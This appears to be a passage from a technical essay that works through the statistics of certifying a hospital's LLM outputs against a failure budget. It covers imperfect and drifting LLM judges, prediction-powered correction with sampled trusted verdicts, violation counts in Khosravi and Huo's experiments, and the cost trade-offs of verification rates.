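If the hospital forgot to correct the limit and tested against 5%, it would need about 41,000 judged outputs, because the judge flags its model 4.74% of the time, which is close to 5%. The certificate would still be valid, since this judge flags any unsafe model at least 7.35% of the time. The same mistake is more dangerous with a judge that misses many failures. Suppose a judge catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good outputs. It would flag only 4.1% of outputs from a model that fails 6% of the time, so that unsafe model would eventually be certified if tested against 5%.

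If the cheap judge costs a tenth as much as the trusted one, running it on every output costs the same per round as sending a random tenth of outputs to the trusted judge. With the cheap judge, the hospital waits 528 rounds for certification instead of 2,470. It also spends less in total, because 528 cheap verdicts cost as much as 53 trusted ones, and the random tenth would require about 247 trusted verdicts. At equal spending per round, the hospital would certify sooner with the cheap judge even if that judge cost nearly half as much as the trusted one.

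False alarms do more harm here than missed failures. The next table keeps the real budget at 5% and the model's failure rate at 2%, and assumes the hospital knows both error rates exactly.

| Failures caught | False alarms | Judged budget | Judged failure rate | Judged outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5.00% | 2.00% | 247 |
| 90% | 0% | 4.50% | 1.80% | 275 |
| 100% | 3% | 7.85% | 4.94% | 449 |
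| 90% | 3% | 7.35% | 4.74% | 528 |
| 60% | 3% | 5.85% | 4.14% | 1,020 |
| 90% | 10% | 14.00% | 11.60% | 1,190 |

A judge that misses a tenth of failures but raises no false alarms adds only 28 outputs to the wait. A false-alarm rate of 3% adds about 200, because good outputs outnumber failures by 49 to one.

### What happens if verdicts flip at random

Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect judges as an open problem, but they include one test of noisy verdicts. On simulated streams with a 30% budget, they reversed each verdict independently with a fixed probability and did not correct the limit for these errors. As that probability rose from zero to 20%, the share of outputs released fell from 59.8% to 35.0%. The average failure rate among released outputs, apparently calculated from the noisy verdicts, rose from 19.1% to 21.7%. The highest rate in any run was 26.5%, below the budget.

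This result offers limited reassurance because the experiment could hardly have produced an unsafe release. A judge that reverses 20% of verdicts has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, so if the real failure rate is R, it flags 20% + 0.6 × R of outputs. A judged rate of 30% then corresponds to a real failure rate of 16.7%. Symmetric flips like these make the uncorrected test stricter than it needs to be whenever real failures are in the minority. A judge that misses 40% of failures and never raises a false alarm would make the test too lenient, because a judged rate of 30% would correspond to a real failure rate of 50%.

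The 30% budget also leaves more room for noise than the hospital's limit does. If 5% of verdicts flip, even a model that never fails has a judged failure rate of 5%, so the hospital could never certify it without correcting the limit. Independent flips also differ from a real judge's errors, which tend to cluster on particular kinds of output.

### Measuring the judge

The hospital has to get the two error rates from somewhere. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start with a small set of outputs that people have labelled. They run the judge on this set and count how many real failures and how many good outputs it flags. These counts give estimates of the TPR and FPR, and so an estimate of the judged budget. They then run the judge on a much larger unlabelled set and certify the model if the share of flags is below a cut-off. At an error level of 5%, the cut-off is

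estimated judged budget − 1.645 × √(V + α² × V(TPR) + (1 − α)² × V(FPR)).

V is the sampling variance of the share of outputs the judge flags when the model is exactly at the limit, and V(TPR) and V(FPR) are the variances of the estimated true and false positive rates. V shrinks as the judge reads more outputs, but V(TPR) and V(FPR) shrink only if people label more outputs.

Suppose the hospital has 500 labelled answers, ten of them failures. The judge catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 3% of the other 490. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the cut-off is then about 5.9% instead of 7.35%. The hospital's judged rate of 4.74% is still below it, but the cut-off varies from one labelled set to another. By Feng and colleagues' formulas, a model that fails 2% of the time would pass about 91% of the time.

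The same 500 labels, used directly to test the failure rate without any LLM judge, would pass the model about 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues give a condition for when the judge helps. With a large labelled set and unlimited judged outputs, their test certifies safe models more often than the direct test exactly when

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)].

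For the hospital, the left side is 0.76 and the right side is 1.94, so the condition fails. Labelling more answers would not change this, because the condition doesn't depend on the number of labels. With a TPR of 90%, the FPR would have to be below about 0.5% for the condition to hold. The judge does much better when failures are common. With a 25% budget and a real failure rate of 15%, the right side is only 0.45, so the same judge is worth using.

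This removes much of the apparent advantage of 528 rounds over 2,470. The 528 figure applies only if someone has already measured the judge, and measuring it well takes more trusted verdicts than certifying the model directly. The approach makes more sense if the hospital can measure the judge once and reuse the result for many certificates, for example after each retraining. The hospital must then assume that the judge's error rates stay the same for the retrained model.

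Feng and colleagues' experiments mostly use budgets that suit their method. Their simulations used a 25% budget, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs. They also tested classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech, and the safety of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, with Llama models as judges. They report that the rate of false certificates stayed within the 5% level. Their test certified more safe models than the direct test when the judge was accurate, and fewer when it was poor.

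In these experiments, a test that knew the judge's exact error rates did better than every practical method, a difference Feng and colleagues call the "Oracle Gap". With unlimited judged outputs, a test with exact rates would certify every safe model, while a test with estimated rates would still miss some. Restricting the estimates to a range based on prior knowledge narrowed the gap, especially with fewer than about 50 labels, but the restriction is only as reliable as that knowledge.

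Two features of the method make it a poor fit for the hospital. It guarantees an error rate of at most 5% plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled failures, and with ten failures that term may not be small. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations lose precision when failures are rare. The test is also designed for a single look at the data, while the hospital wants to look after every answer.

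To check results continuously, the hospital could take lower confidence limits for the TPR and FPR, compute the judged budget from them, and play the betting game against that budget. Lower limits are cautious for both rates because underestimating either one lowers the judged budget. With the 500 labels above, the exact 95% lower limits are about 61% for the TPR and 1.9% for the FPR. The judged budget drops to about 4.8%, barely above the model's 4.74%, so certification would take hundreds of thousands of answers.

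### Error rates that don't stay put

Even perfectly measured error rates can go out of date. Suppose the hospital tests against 7.35%, but the judge's FPR has fallen from 3% to 1% since it was measured. The judge now flags 7.2% of outputs from a model that fails 7% of the time, so the hospital would eventually certify that model. Any model with a real failure rate below about 7.1% would pass. An outdated TPR raises the effective limit less. If the judge catches 80% of failures instead of 90%, the limit rises only to about 5.6%.

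A judge's FPR can fall even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose it raises false alarms on 1% of good routine answers and 11% of good difficult ones. If a fifth of the good answers are difficult, the overall rate is 3%. If a quieter season halves that share, the overall rate falls to 2%. The test would treat the drop in false alarms as evidence of a better model, and the hospital would certify models that fail up to 6.1% of the time.

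The score threshold has a similar effect. A strict threshold releases mostly easy answers, on which the cheap judge may make fewer mistakes than on the extra answers a permissive threshold would release. Khosravi and Huo's procedure tests 15 thresholds, so the hospital would have to measure the error rates separately at each one, and it would have few labelled failures to use at the strictest.

More verdicts from the cheaper judge cannot reveal such changes. A judged rate of 4.74% could come from a model that fails 2% of the time and a judge with the error rates above. It could also come from a model that fails 5.3% of the time and a judge that catches 90% of failures and never raises a false alarm. Only the first model is safe, but the judge flags outputs at the same rate in both cases.

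Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*, prove that a judge with unknown biases is not enough to reliably choose the best of several AI systems. For any method that relies only on such a judge, two situations produce identical data but have different best systems, so in at least one of them the method picks the wrong system at least half the time, however much data it collects.

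### Correcting cheap verdicts with a few trusted ones

Random trusted verdicts can repair the cheap ones as they arrive. The cheap judge reads every output, and a coin with probability π sends some of them to the trusted judge as well. Counting a fail as 1 and a pass as 0, the hospital records

cheap verdict + (B/π) × (trusted verdict − cheap verdict),

where B is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. In the running example, the cheap verdicts average 4.74% and the weighted differences average −2.74%, which together give the real failure rate of 2%. This is the forecast formula of Xu and colleagues with the cheap verdict as the forecast. Statisticians call the approach prediction-powered inference.

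A cheap judge that forecasts badly adds noise to the average but does not bias it. This holds even if the judge's error rates change, so the hospital never has to measure them.

This safety gives up most of the speed gain. If the trusted judge reads a random 10% of answers and the hospital uses the raw cheap verdicts, the betting game takes about 1,870 rounds with the best constant bet. Raw flags overstate the danger, because only 38% of flagged answers are real failures. Replacing each flag with 0.38 and each pass with 0.002, the real failure rate among unflagged answers, shortens the wait to about 1,710 rounds. That is 31% less than the 2,470 rounds needed without the cheap judge, but more than three times the 528 needed if the cheap judge's error rates were known.

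The hospital can also use the flags to choose which answers the trusted judge reads. If it sends the trusted judge 30% of flagged answers and 9% of the rest, the judge still reads about 10% of all answers, and the wait falls to about 1,470 rounds.

The cheap judge's cost may cancel these gains. If it costs a tenth as much as the trusted judge, running it on every output doubles the spending per round. The same money would buy trusted verdicts on a random 20% of outputs, which would certify the model in about 1,235 rounds without a cheap judge. With a blind coin at 10%, adding the cheap judge is worthwhile only if its verdict costs less than about 4.5% of a trusted one. With the better-chosen rates, the threshold is about 7%.

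Human reviewers are expensive enough to meet that condition. Ao and colleagues assume that a human audit costs 20 times as much as a judge's score, with typical prices of $0.20 and $0.01. In their simulations, the anytime-valid intervals covered the true value more than 98% of the time, against a target of 95%. Auditing in proportion to the expected size of the judge's error gained 48% over uniform auditing, and Ao and colleagues estimate overall savings of 70% to 90%. However, all the data are synthetic, and the judge in their basic simulation is very informative because its score is the true outcome plus a constant 0.1 and a little noise. A judge that misses a tenth of rare failures would save less.

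### How much sooner does an alarm come?

The same correction can speed up the monitoring that follows certification. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a model's average error since deployment exceeds its normal level by more than a set tolerance. At each step, the monitor receives one example with a true label and fifteen labelled only by a second model. It has a proven limit on false alarms that holds at all times, whatever the second model's accuracy.

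In one experiment, a small language model was monitored as it answered questions, which became harder at step 200. The average error passed the permitted level at step 280. With true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. Adding the second model's labels moved the alarm to about step 500, shortening the delay from about 250 steps to 220.

A better second model helped more. With GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, the alarm came at step 450, so the delay was about a third shorter than with true labels alone. With the weakest, a three-billion-parameter model whose labels counted at full weight, the alarm came at step 528, and the extra labels made almost no difference.

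Cheap labels can even delay an alarm. A corrected result can fall below 0 or above 1, and a test has to allow for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues show that the correction brings the alarm forward only if it removes enough noise to offset the wider range. They reduce the weight of the cheap labels when these have agreed poorly with the true labels in past data. With the weakest model, this brought the alarm forward to step 509. By the same calculation, the hospital would give each cheap flag a weight of about 0.38.

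Relying on cheap labels alone did worse. Zhang and colleagues added increasing random noise to the images shown to a classifier, and its average error passed the limit at step 600. The corrected method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a method using only true labels did so at about step 800. A method that used only cheap labels after deployment had raised no alarm when the test ended.

### When the judge itself changes

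The correction protects the hospital against changes in the cheap judge, but it assumes that the trusted judge doesn't change. If the trusted judge is an LLM behind another company's interface, the company may update it without notice. A stricter judge makes a healthy model look worse, but a more lenient one is the greater danger for certification, because it passes outputs that should fail and the player's wealth grows on false evidence.

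*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds a check for such changes to a monitor that runs a cheap judge on every output and a strong judge on a sample. The operator regularly has the strong judge rescore some of a fixed set of human-labeled outputs, called anchors. The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the strong judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. A separate e-process tests for this shift. If it raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of outputs afterwards, the operator blames the strong judge.

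Li tested this on ratings of chatbot responses and of summaries, in streams of 1,200 outputs with a change after the first 300. One change replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most measures. With 200 anchors and one anchor re-scored for every five outputs, the check detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every twenty outputs, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on chatbot responses and 4 of 60 on summaries.

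With too few anchors, the operator can also blame the product when the judge has changed. When Li artificially made the judge much harsher, the check with the smaller set of anchors reacted so slowly that the main monitor usually raised its alarm first. The operator would have blamed the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot responses and 58 of 60 on summaries. In another test, Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, used the larger set of anchors and waited up to 300 outputs after the main alarm before assigning blame. Including runs in which the product also got worse, the check correctly identified the judge as a cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot responses and all 120 on summaries.

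These checks use up much of the savings. Li's main set-up, which runs the strong judge on 30% of outputs and includes the frequent anchor checks, costs about 64% as much as running the strong judge on everything. Its cheap judge costs an eighth as much as the strong one, which is too expensive for the combination to be worthwhile in the hospital's example.

The check may also detect a change in the judge only after the certificate has been issued. On chatbot responses, it needed a median of 498 outputs to detect the more lenient judge. The hospital's test with corrected cheap verdicts takes about 1,470 to 1,870 rounds, so the anchors would probably expose a judge that turned lenient near the start. But a judge that turned lenient in the last few hundred rounds could help to certify an unsafe model before the anchors revealed the change, and the hospital would then have to withdraw the certificate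 and start again. The hospital could prevent silent updates by running a fixed version of the judge on its own machines, but the weekly retraining could still produce kinds of failure that the judge is worse at catching.

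## Does the certificate hold in practice when few outputs are judged?

Khosravi and Huo used MATH-200, a set of 200 mathematics problems, to test judging only a random fraction of outputs. An exact-match check replaced the LLM judge, and the error budget was 40%. They ran the test 20 times at each of four verification rates, with 2,000 rounds per run.

| Verification rate π | Final failure rate among released outputs | Share of outputs released | Round of first certificate | Runs with a violation |
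|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30.7% ± 0.4 | 92.8% | 70 ± 16 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 29.1% ± 1.1 | 86.1% | 138 ± 37 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.2 | 24.7% ± 4.5 | 70.6% | 312 ± 79 | 6 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 17.8% ± 5.1 | 46.7% | 705 ± 238 | 6 of 20 |

The delay grew roughly as the theory predicts. The first certificate took 2.0, 4.5 and 10.1 times as long as under full verification, compared with predictions of 2, 5 and 10. The gap between 4.5 and 5, at π = 0.2, is small enough to be due to chance.

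The system released fewer outputs at low verification rates partly because it started releasing them later. But even after the first certificate, it released only about 72% of outputs at π = 0.1, compared with 96% under full verification. With fewer verdicts, permissive thresholds took longer to certify, so the system spent more of each run on strict ones, which also lowered the final failure rate.

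### A safe average and a rising count

Khosravi and Huo's theorem and the hospital's contract both cover every round. Khosravi and Huo conclude that the certificate is valid at every judging rate because the final failure rate is always below 40%, but a run that ends at 18% may have been above 40% earlier. The last column of the table is meant to show how many runs did this, and the number rises from one in 20 to six in 20.

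Six violations in 20 runs would not refute the theorem, which allows a run to exceed α plus the shrinking term with probability up to 2δ. If δ was 0.10, as in the main experiments, that is up to 20%, or four runs in 20 on average. At a probability of 20%, six or more of 20 runs would exceed the limit about one time in five.

The samples are also small. Six out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54% for the true violation rate. Comparing one violation with six using Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. A trend test across all four rates gives a p-value of about 0.03, assuming the runs at different rates were independent. The rise is therefore probably real and needs an explanation.

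### Every threshold was probably safe

The most worrying explanation, that sampling led the system to falsely certify an unsafe threshold and release outputs under it, is very unlikely given the figures for full verification. In those runs the system released about 1,856 of the 2,000 outputs, and about 570 of these failed. Even if all 144 withheld outputs had failed too, the overall failure rate would have been below 36%, so an operator could have released everything and stayed within the 40% budget.

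If releasing everything is safe, stricter thresholds should be safe too, unless the confidence score ranks answers badly. The score seems to have ranked them well, since the system's failure rate was much lower when it released fewer answers. So the procedure probably had no unsafe threshold to certify by mistake.

The theory also predicts fewer false certificates at low judging rates within a fixed number of rounds. At π = 0.1, the player gets about 200 verdicts in 2,000 rounds, rather than one per round, and so has fewer chances of a misleading winning streak. With Khosravi and Huo's standard settings, at most 5% of runs should produce a false certificate. Even at 5%, six or more in 20 runs would occur about once in 3,000 such experiments, so six would point to a fault in the software.

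The experiment is a good test of the delay, but it cannot show whether the procedure rejects unsafe thresholds, because it included none.

### What counts as a violation

Khosravi and Huo count violations in two ways. In their main study of eight benchmarks, a run has a violation if its failure rate rises above α at any point after the first 500 releases (the burn-in). In a live experiment on mathematics problems, the rate has to rise above α plus the shrinking term. They do not say which rule they used in the sampling experiment, or whether it had a burn-in.

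Under either rule, a burn-in of 500 releases should have left almost no violations. A run needs more than 200 failures to be above 40% after 500 releases, but at π = 0.1 the average run had only about 166 failures across its 934 releases.

Adding the shrinking term would rule out nearly all violations, even without a burn-in. In Khosravi and Huo's proof, the term is about 30 percentage points after 32 releases if δ is 0.10. A run would then need 23 failures in its first 32 releases to count as a violation, which is almost impossible when fewer than 36% of outputs fail. The recorded violations were almost certainly runs in which the failure rate rose above 40%, without the added term, soon after the first release.

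The live experiment gives another reason to doubt that the burn-in was always 500 releases. With every output checked and a budget of 40%, the failure rate in one run peaked at 57.7%, yet Khosravi and Huo recorded no violations in 20 runs. After 500 releases, the shrinking term in their proof is only about 8 points, so that peak should have counted as a violation. A baseline that released everything peaked at 59.3%, although its overall failure rate was 51.2%. A deviation that large is very unlikely after 500 releases, so the peaks probably came earlier.

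### Bad luck in the first few releases

A running failure rate is very unstable at the start. If the first released output fails, the rate is 100%. If the first passes and the second fails, it is 50%. Suppose that 18% of released outputs fail, which is about the average at π = 0.1. The running rate will then exceed 40% within two releases in about a third of runs, and at some point in about 38% of them. That is seven or eight runs in 20, close to the six that Khosravi and Huo recorded at each of the two lowest judging rates.

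This instability can't explain the rise by itself, because every run has a first release, whatever the verification rate. It could if the burn-in lasted a fixed number of rounds, for example if the software ignored the first 150. Under full verification, the system starts releasing around round 70, so the unstable period ends before the software starts counting violations. At π = 0.5, the first release comes after round 150 in more than a third of runs, and at the two lowest rates it nearly always does. We would then expect about 0, 3, 7 and 7 violations in 20 runs, compared with the recorded 1, 3, 6 and 6. This is a guess about the software, but it fits the counts without any failure of the certificate.

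In Khosravi and Huo's other results, the peak failure rate was lower with a longer burn-in. On a medical benchmark with a 20% budget, the highest running failure rate was 14.9% with a burn-in of 100 releases and 12.0% with one of 1,000. The final failure rate was 11.4% in both cases. Their main study used a 500-release burn-in and much longer streams, and there were no violations in 480 runs, although the system released nothing in about 150 of them.

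Early bad luck can push the hospital above its 5% limit at any verification rate. Suppose it certifies a threshold with a true failure rate of 2%. A single failure among the first 19 released answers puts the running rate above 5%, and this happens in about 32% of cases. Over the whole deployment, the rate goes above 5% at some point in about 39% of cases, even though the certificate is correct. After 100 answers, the chance of being above the limit is under 2%. The hospital would therefore often break a contract that applies from the first answer. Setting a minimum number of answers before the limit applies would remove most of this risk.

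### Ten passes over the same problems

MATH-200 has 200 problems and the stream has 2,000 rounds, so each run presumably goes through the problems ten times. Consistent with this, the final failure rate under full verification had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across runs, whereas 1,856 independent outputs would give about 1.1 points.

Repetition makes the later part of a run more predictable, because each pass contains the same failures in a different order. If anything, this should prevent late violations, and repetition has little effect on the first few releases, so it probably doesn't explain the rising count.

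The 20 runs are less informative because they all use the same problems, with different orders and coin tosses. If the confidence score happens to work especially well on these problems, the results of all 20 runs will look better, and further runs on the same problems would not reveal this.

### Records that would settle the matter

Three facts about each violation would distinguish these explanations: how many outputs the system had released by then, which threshold it was using, and what share of that threshold's outputs fail across all 200 problems. For example, a violation after five releases under a threshold with an 18% failure rate is bad luck, but a violation under a threshold with a 45% failure rate would be a false certificate. Running the same procedure on 2,000 different problems could test the effect of repetition.

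Khosravi and Huo's public repository includes their code and summary results but not the raw output of individual runs, so someone would have to repeat the experiment. At 17 seconds per answer, sampling five answers to each of 200 problems would take less than five hours, and replaying the stream would take very little computing. With 1,000 runs at each rate instead of 20, the uncertainty in a violation rate of 30% would shrink to about ±3 percentage points.

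### Tests with unsafe streams

Direct evidence about false certificates comes from experiments in which every output was checked. Khosravi and Huo simulated streams with a 30% budget and grids of 10 to 100 thresholds, some of them unsafe, and found no false certificates in 200 runs.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested a similar anytime-valid monitor on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. In 16 cases, Kotte applied a release threshold set on one dataset to another where the model's average error exceeded the target. The monitor certified none of the 16. It released 65% to 97% of outputs on streams where the target was achievable, so it was not simply refusing everything. A fixed threshold and a standard method that adjusts the threshold after each result each exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 cases. However,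 zero false certificates in 16 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, and Kotte's monitor needs feedback on every output.

The missing test is a simulation with a threshold just above the budget and a low verification rate, repeated a few thousand times. It needs only random passes and fails, not a language model. The proof already predicts the result, so the simulation would mainly help catch software mistakes, such as a cap on the bets that ignores the verification rate.

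Even if the software is correct, a large share of *certificates* can be false when verdicts are scarce, because the error level δ limits only the share of all *runs* that end in a false certificate. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) shows that a procedure that issues certificates in at most a share δ of runs can be valid even if every certificate it issues is wrong. Suppose a hospital allows each new model 1,000 rounds to qualify, judges 10% of outputs, and certifies only 15% of models. With δ = 0.10, up to two thirds of those certificates could be false without breaking the guarantee.

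That is a worst case, since a test with few verdicts has few chances to go wrong. But the hospital should be more suspicious of a certificate if most of the models it tests are unsafe. This was not a concern in Khosravi and Huo's experiment, because even at π = 0.1 the first certificate usually came well before the end of the run.

### The run with an actual LLM judge

Khosravi and Huo repeated the sampling experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the LLM judge whose speed they measured. The delay again grew roughly as 1/π, from 23 rounds under full verification to 256 at π = 0.1. They do not report failure rates or violations for these runs.

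The figure of 23 rounds is suspiciously low. With a 40% budget, the betting rule multiplies wealth by at most 1.33 after a pass. If this experiment used 15 thresholds and δ = 0.10, as the main study did, a certificate takes at least 21 rounds, even without a single failure. The LLM judge must therefore have passed nearly every output that counted towards the first certificate. Under the exact-match check, no threshold did nearly as well, and the first certificate took 70 rounds on average.

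The likely reason is that the judge missed many wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also generated the answers in Khosravi and Huo's timing test on MATH-200, so it may have been judging its own answers. The certificates could still be valid for the judge's verdicts at any verification rate, but be poor evidence of how many answers were correct. Checking the released answers against the answer key would show how much the judge's verdicts differed from the true results.

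## What a lower verification rate saves

Khosravi and Huo report that judging a tenth of outputs cut their LLM judge's running time by 90%, from 6,320 seconds to 630. Both times are for a stream of 2,000 outputs, so they show the judge's running time per round but not per certificate.

### Calls per round and calls per certificate

The number of judge calls up to the first certificate is the verification rate times the round of that certificate. The table lists this number for both of Khosravi and Huo's sampling experiments and converts it to time at 3.16 seconds per LLM-judge call.

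| Rate π | Exact match: first certificate | Calls by then | LLM judge: first certificate | Calls by then | Judge time by then | Judge time over 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | round 70 | 70 | round 23 | 23 | 73 s | 6,320 s |
| 0.5 | round 138 | 69 | round 46 | 23 | 73 s | 3,160 s |
| 0.2 | round 312 | 62 | round 118 | 24 | 75 s | 1,280 s |
| 0.1 | round 705 | 70 | round 256 | 26 | 81 s | 630 s |

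A certificate took 62 to 70 calls in the first experiment and 23 to 26 in the second, with no sign that a lower verification rate reduced the number. *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) proves more generally that the expected total cost of a sequential test is the average cost per round times the expected number of rounds. If each call costs c and a certificate needs N calls, judging each output with probability π lowers the average cost per round to πc but raises the expected number of rounds to N/π, so the expected total cost is cN at every rate.

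The 90% saving therefore comes almost entirely after the first certificate, when the run with full verification made 1,977 judge calls and the run at π = 0.1 made about 173. Those later calls help certify more permissive thresholds and can reveal a rise in the failure rate. An operator who needed neither could stop judging at the first certificate, after using the judge for little more than a minute at any of the four rates.

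Sampling can increase the computing time needed for a certificate if an operator generates answers only to test a model before deployment. The certificate requires 23 answers with full verification and 256 at π = 0.1. At Khosravi and Huo's figure of about 17 seconds per answer, generating them takes six and a half minutes and 73 minutes, respectively. With the judge's time added, the certificate takes 464 seconds of computing with full verification and about 4,430 seconds at π = 0.1. Generating a test answer takes five times as long as judging it, so it makes no sense to leave one unjudged.

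### A fast judge can be an expensive one

Khosravi and Huo report their LLM judge's speed but not its accuracy, so the certificate that took 630 seconds may be a poor one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, measured speed and accuracy for several ways of checking answers to competition mathematics problems. One method is to ask the model that wrote an answer whether the answer is correct. This accepted 72.5% of correct answers and 54.5% of wrong ones. Another is to solve the problem again with an eight-billion-parameter model and check whether the answers match. This accepted 80.2% of correct answers and 9.0% of wrong ones.

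If Khosravi and Huo's judge were as lenient as the first check, a model that actually fails 69% of the time would pass their 40% limit on judged failures. With the second check, the same limit would correspond to an actual failure rate of 28%.

A checking method's accuracy also determines how many checks a certificate needs. With a 5% budget, a model that fails 2% of the time and an error level of 5%, an operator who knows the method's error rates and corrects the limit for them would need about 42,000 checks when asking the model about its own answers, and about 2,300 when solving each problem again. Asking the model generates no text, but few operators could wait for 42,000 outputs.

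A smaller re-solving model needs less computing. With 1.7 billion parameters, it accepted 79.5% of correct answers and 10.6% of wrong ones, so the certificate would need about 2,500 checks. Each check takes less than a fifth as much computing, measured in generated tokens weighted by model size, and the whole certificate takes about 80% less. Checking a random fraction of outputs cannot produce this kind of saving. However, Lee and colleagues had only 99 wrong answers to test, and the method works only on questions whose answers a program can compare, which rules out most of the hospital's questions.

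### The best constant rate

If calls per certificate don't depend on the rate, an operator choosing a constant rate is trading the cost of continued judging against the cost of waiting. Let w be the cost of one round of waiting, which for an operator who releases nothing before the first certificate is the value of one withheld output. Over T rounds, the total is

total cost = cπT + wN/π.

The first term is the price of judging at rate π throughout, and the second is the price of waiting N/π rounds. Raising π slightly increases the first term in proportion to cT and reduces the second in proportion to wN/π². The two effects balance at

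π = √(wN/(cT)),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Below that cap, the operator spends equal amounts on judging and waiting.

The values N = 70 and T = 2,000 come from Khosravi and Huo's first experiment. If one round of waiting counts the same as one judge call, the best constant rate is 0.19. The table compares this rate with other schedules, measuring both waiting and judging in judge calls.

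| Schedule | Judge calls | Rounds of waiting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge everything | 2,000 | 70 | 2,070 |
| Constant 5% | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Constant 10% | 200 | 700 | 900 |
| Constant 19% | 374 | 374 | 748 |
| Everything until the certificate, then 19% | 431 | 70 | 501 |
| Everything until the certificate, then 5% | 167 | 70 | 237 |

The best constant rate, 19%, costs about a third as much as judging everything, but three times as much as judging everything until the certificate is issued and 5% afterwards. About half of the difference between those last two policies comes from judging fewer outputs later on, which makes a rise in the failure rate harder to notice. A fairer comparison keeps the later rate at 19%, and judging everything first then saves a third of the constant rate's cost. Changing the rate helps because a low rate before the certificate only delays it,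 whereas the operator may not need the extra verdicts that a high rate provides afterwards.

The best rate depends on what a withheld output is worth. If a doctor has to answer each question that the hospital's model isn't yet allowed to answer, a round of waiting could easily cost more than 29 judge calls. With these values of N and T, the best constant rate is then 100%. If an output is worth less than 0.14 of a judge call, judging at any constant rate costs more than it saves. At exactly 0.14, the best rate is 7% and the certificate arrives halfway through the stream. Judging and waiting then cost the operator the equivalent of 280 judge calls, the same as releasing nothing.

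The formula also requires a guess at N. A moderately bad guess does little harm: if N is four times as large as expected, the chosen rate is half what it should be and the cost is 25% above the minimum. But N can be further off than that. Suppose the hospital planned for the 247 verdicts needed at a 2% failure rate, but its model failed 4% of the time, which takes about 2,660. The hospital's judging rate would be less than a third of the best one, and over a long enough stream its costs would be 79% above the minimum. Judging every output until the certificate is issued requires no such guess, though it needs a limit on calls in case the model is unsafe.

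Square-root rules like this are common when reducing one loss increases another. In the rating problem of Angelopoulos and colleagues, the best constant rate for using the expensive rater is proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's price divided by the expensive rater's. The best rate also depends on how far the cheap ratings are from the expensive ones, and if they are too far off, the expensive rater should score everything. Their rule concerns the precision of an estimate under a fixed budget, so it doesn't account for waiting time.

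The hospital's full procedure needs about 780 judge calls to certify a threshold that releases 60% of answers. If the hospital handles 500 answers a week for a year, and each answer spent waiting for the certificate again counts as one judge call, the best constant judging rate is 17%. At that rate, the certificate would take about 4,500 answers, or nine weeks, and the year's total, including waiting, would be equivalent to about 9,000 judge calls. Judging every answer until certification and 5% afterwards would produce the certificate in 11 days and reduce the total to about 2,800.

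### Costs outside the formula

The formula treats waiting as over once the first threshold is certified, but a strict first threshold still withholds many outputs. Khosravi and Huo's release rates show how much this adds:

| Rate π | Judge calls | Outputs withheld | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2,000 | 144 | 2,144 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 278 | 1,278 |
| 0.2 | 405 | 588 | 993 |
| 0.1 | 199 | 1,066 | 1,265 |

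The system withheld 1.5 to 2.1 times as many outputs as it produced before the first certificate. If a withheld output counts the same as one judge call, 0.2 still gives the lowest total of the four rates, which agrees with the formula's 0.19. However, that total is 993 instead of about 750.

Some of the withheld outputs were faulty, so withholding them was no loss. The average failure rates imply that the system released about 1,290 correct answers with full verification, 1,060 at π = 0.2 and 770 at π = 0.1. Reducing verification from 100% to 20% saved seven judge calls for each correct answer lost. Reducing it further to 10% saved only 206 more calls and lost about 295 more correct answers. This second reduction is worthwhile only if an operator values a correct answer at less than 0.7 of a judge call.

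Drift adds to the cost because every restart requires a new certificate. T is then the time between restarts, not the life of the deployment. With Khosravi and Huo's figures for moderate drift (100 to 400 rounds per restart, with restarts 1,000 to 2,000 rounds apart) and w = c, the best constant rate is between 22% and 63%, above the 10% in their cost example. In the worst case, with 400 calls needed every 1,000 rounds, the best constant rate costs 1,265 per restart, more than the 1,000 it would cost to release nothing. Judging everything until each certificate is issued and 5% afterwards costs 830, so the deployment is worthwhile here only with the changing schedule.

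The formula also assumes that the judge can score outputs as fast as the service produces them. One copy of Khosravi and Huo's judge can read about 1,140 outputs an hour. That is enough for a model that takes 17 seconds per answer, but a service with 10,000 outputs an hour could judge at most 11% of them with one copy. Until it has a certificate, such a service can judge every output only if it rents more copies of the judge or limits its traffic.

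### When a constant low rate is the right choice

A hard cap on calls per hour is the clearest case for a constant low rate. If the cap is below the traffic, the operator should judge as many outputs as the cap allows. Judging each output with probability π, equal to the cap divided by the traffic, does this on average. The wait in hours then depends only on the cap. If one judge can read 1,140 outputs an hour, 247 verdicts take 13 minutes, even though more than 2,000 outputs arrive in that time. Busy services can therefore sample at low rates without waiting long, but the hospital, with 500 answers a week, cannot.

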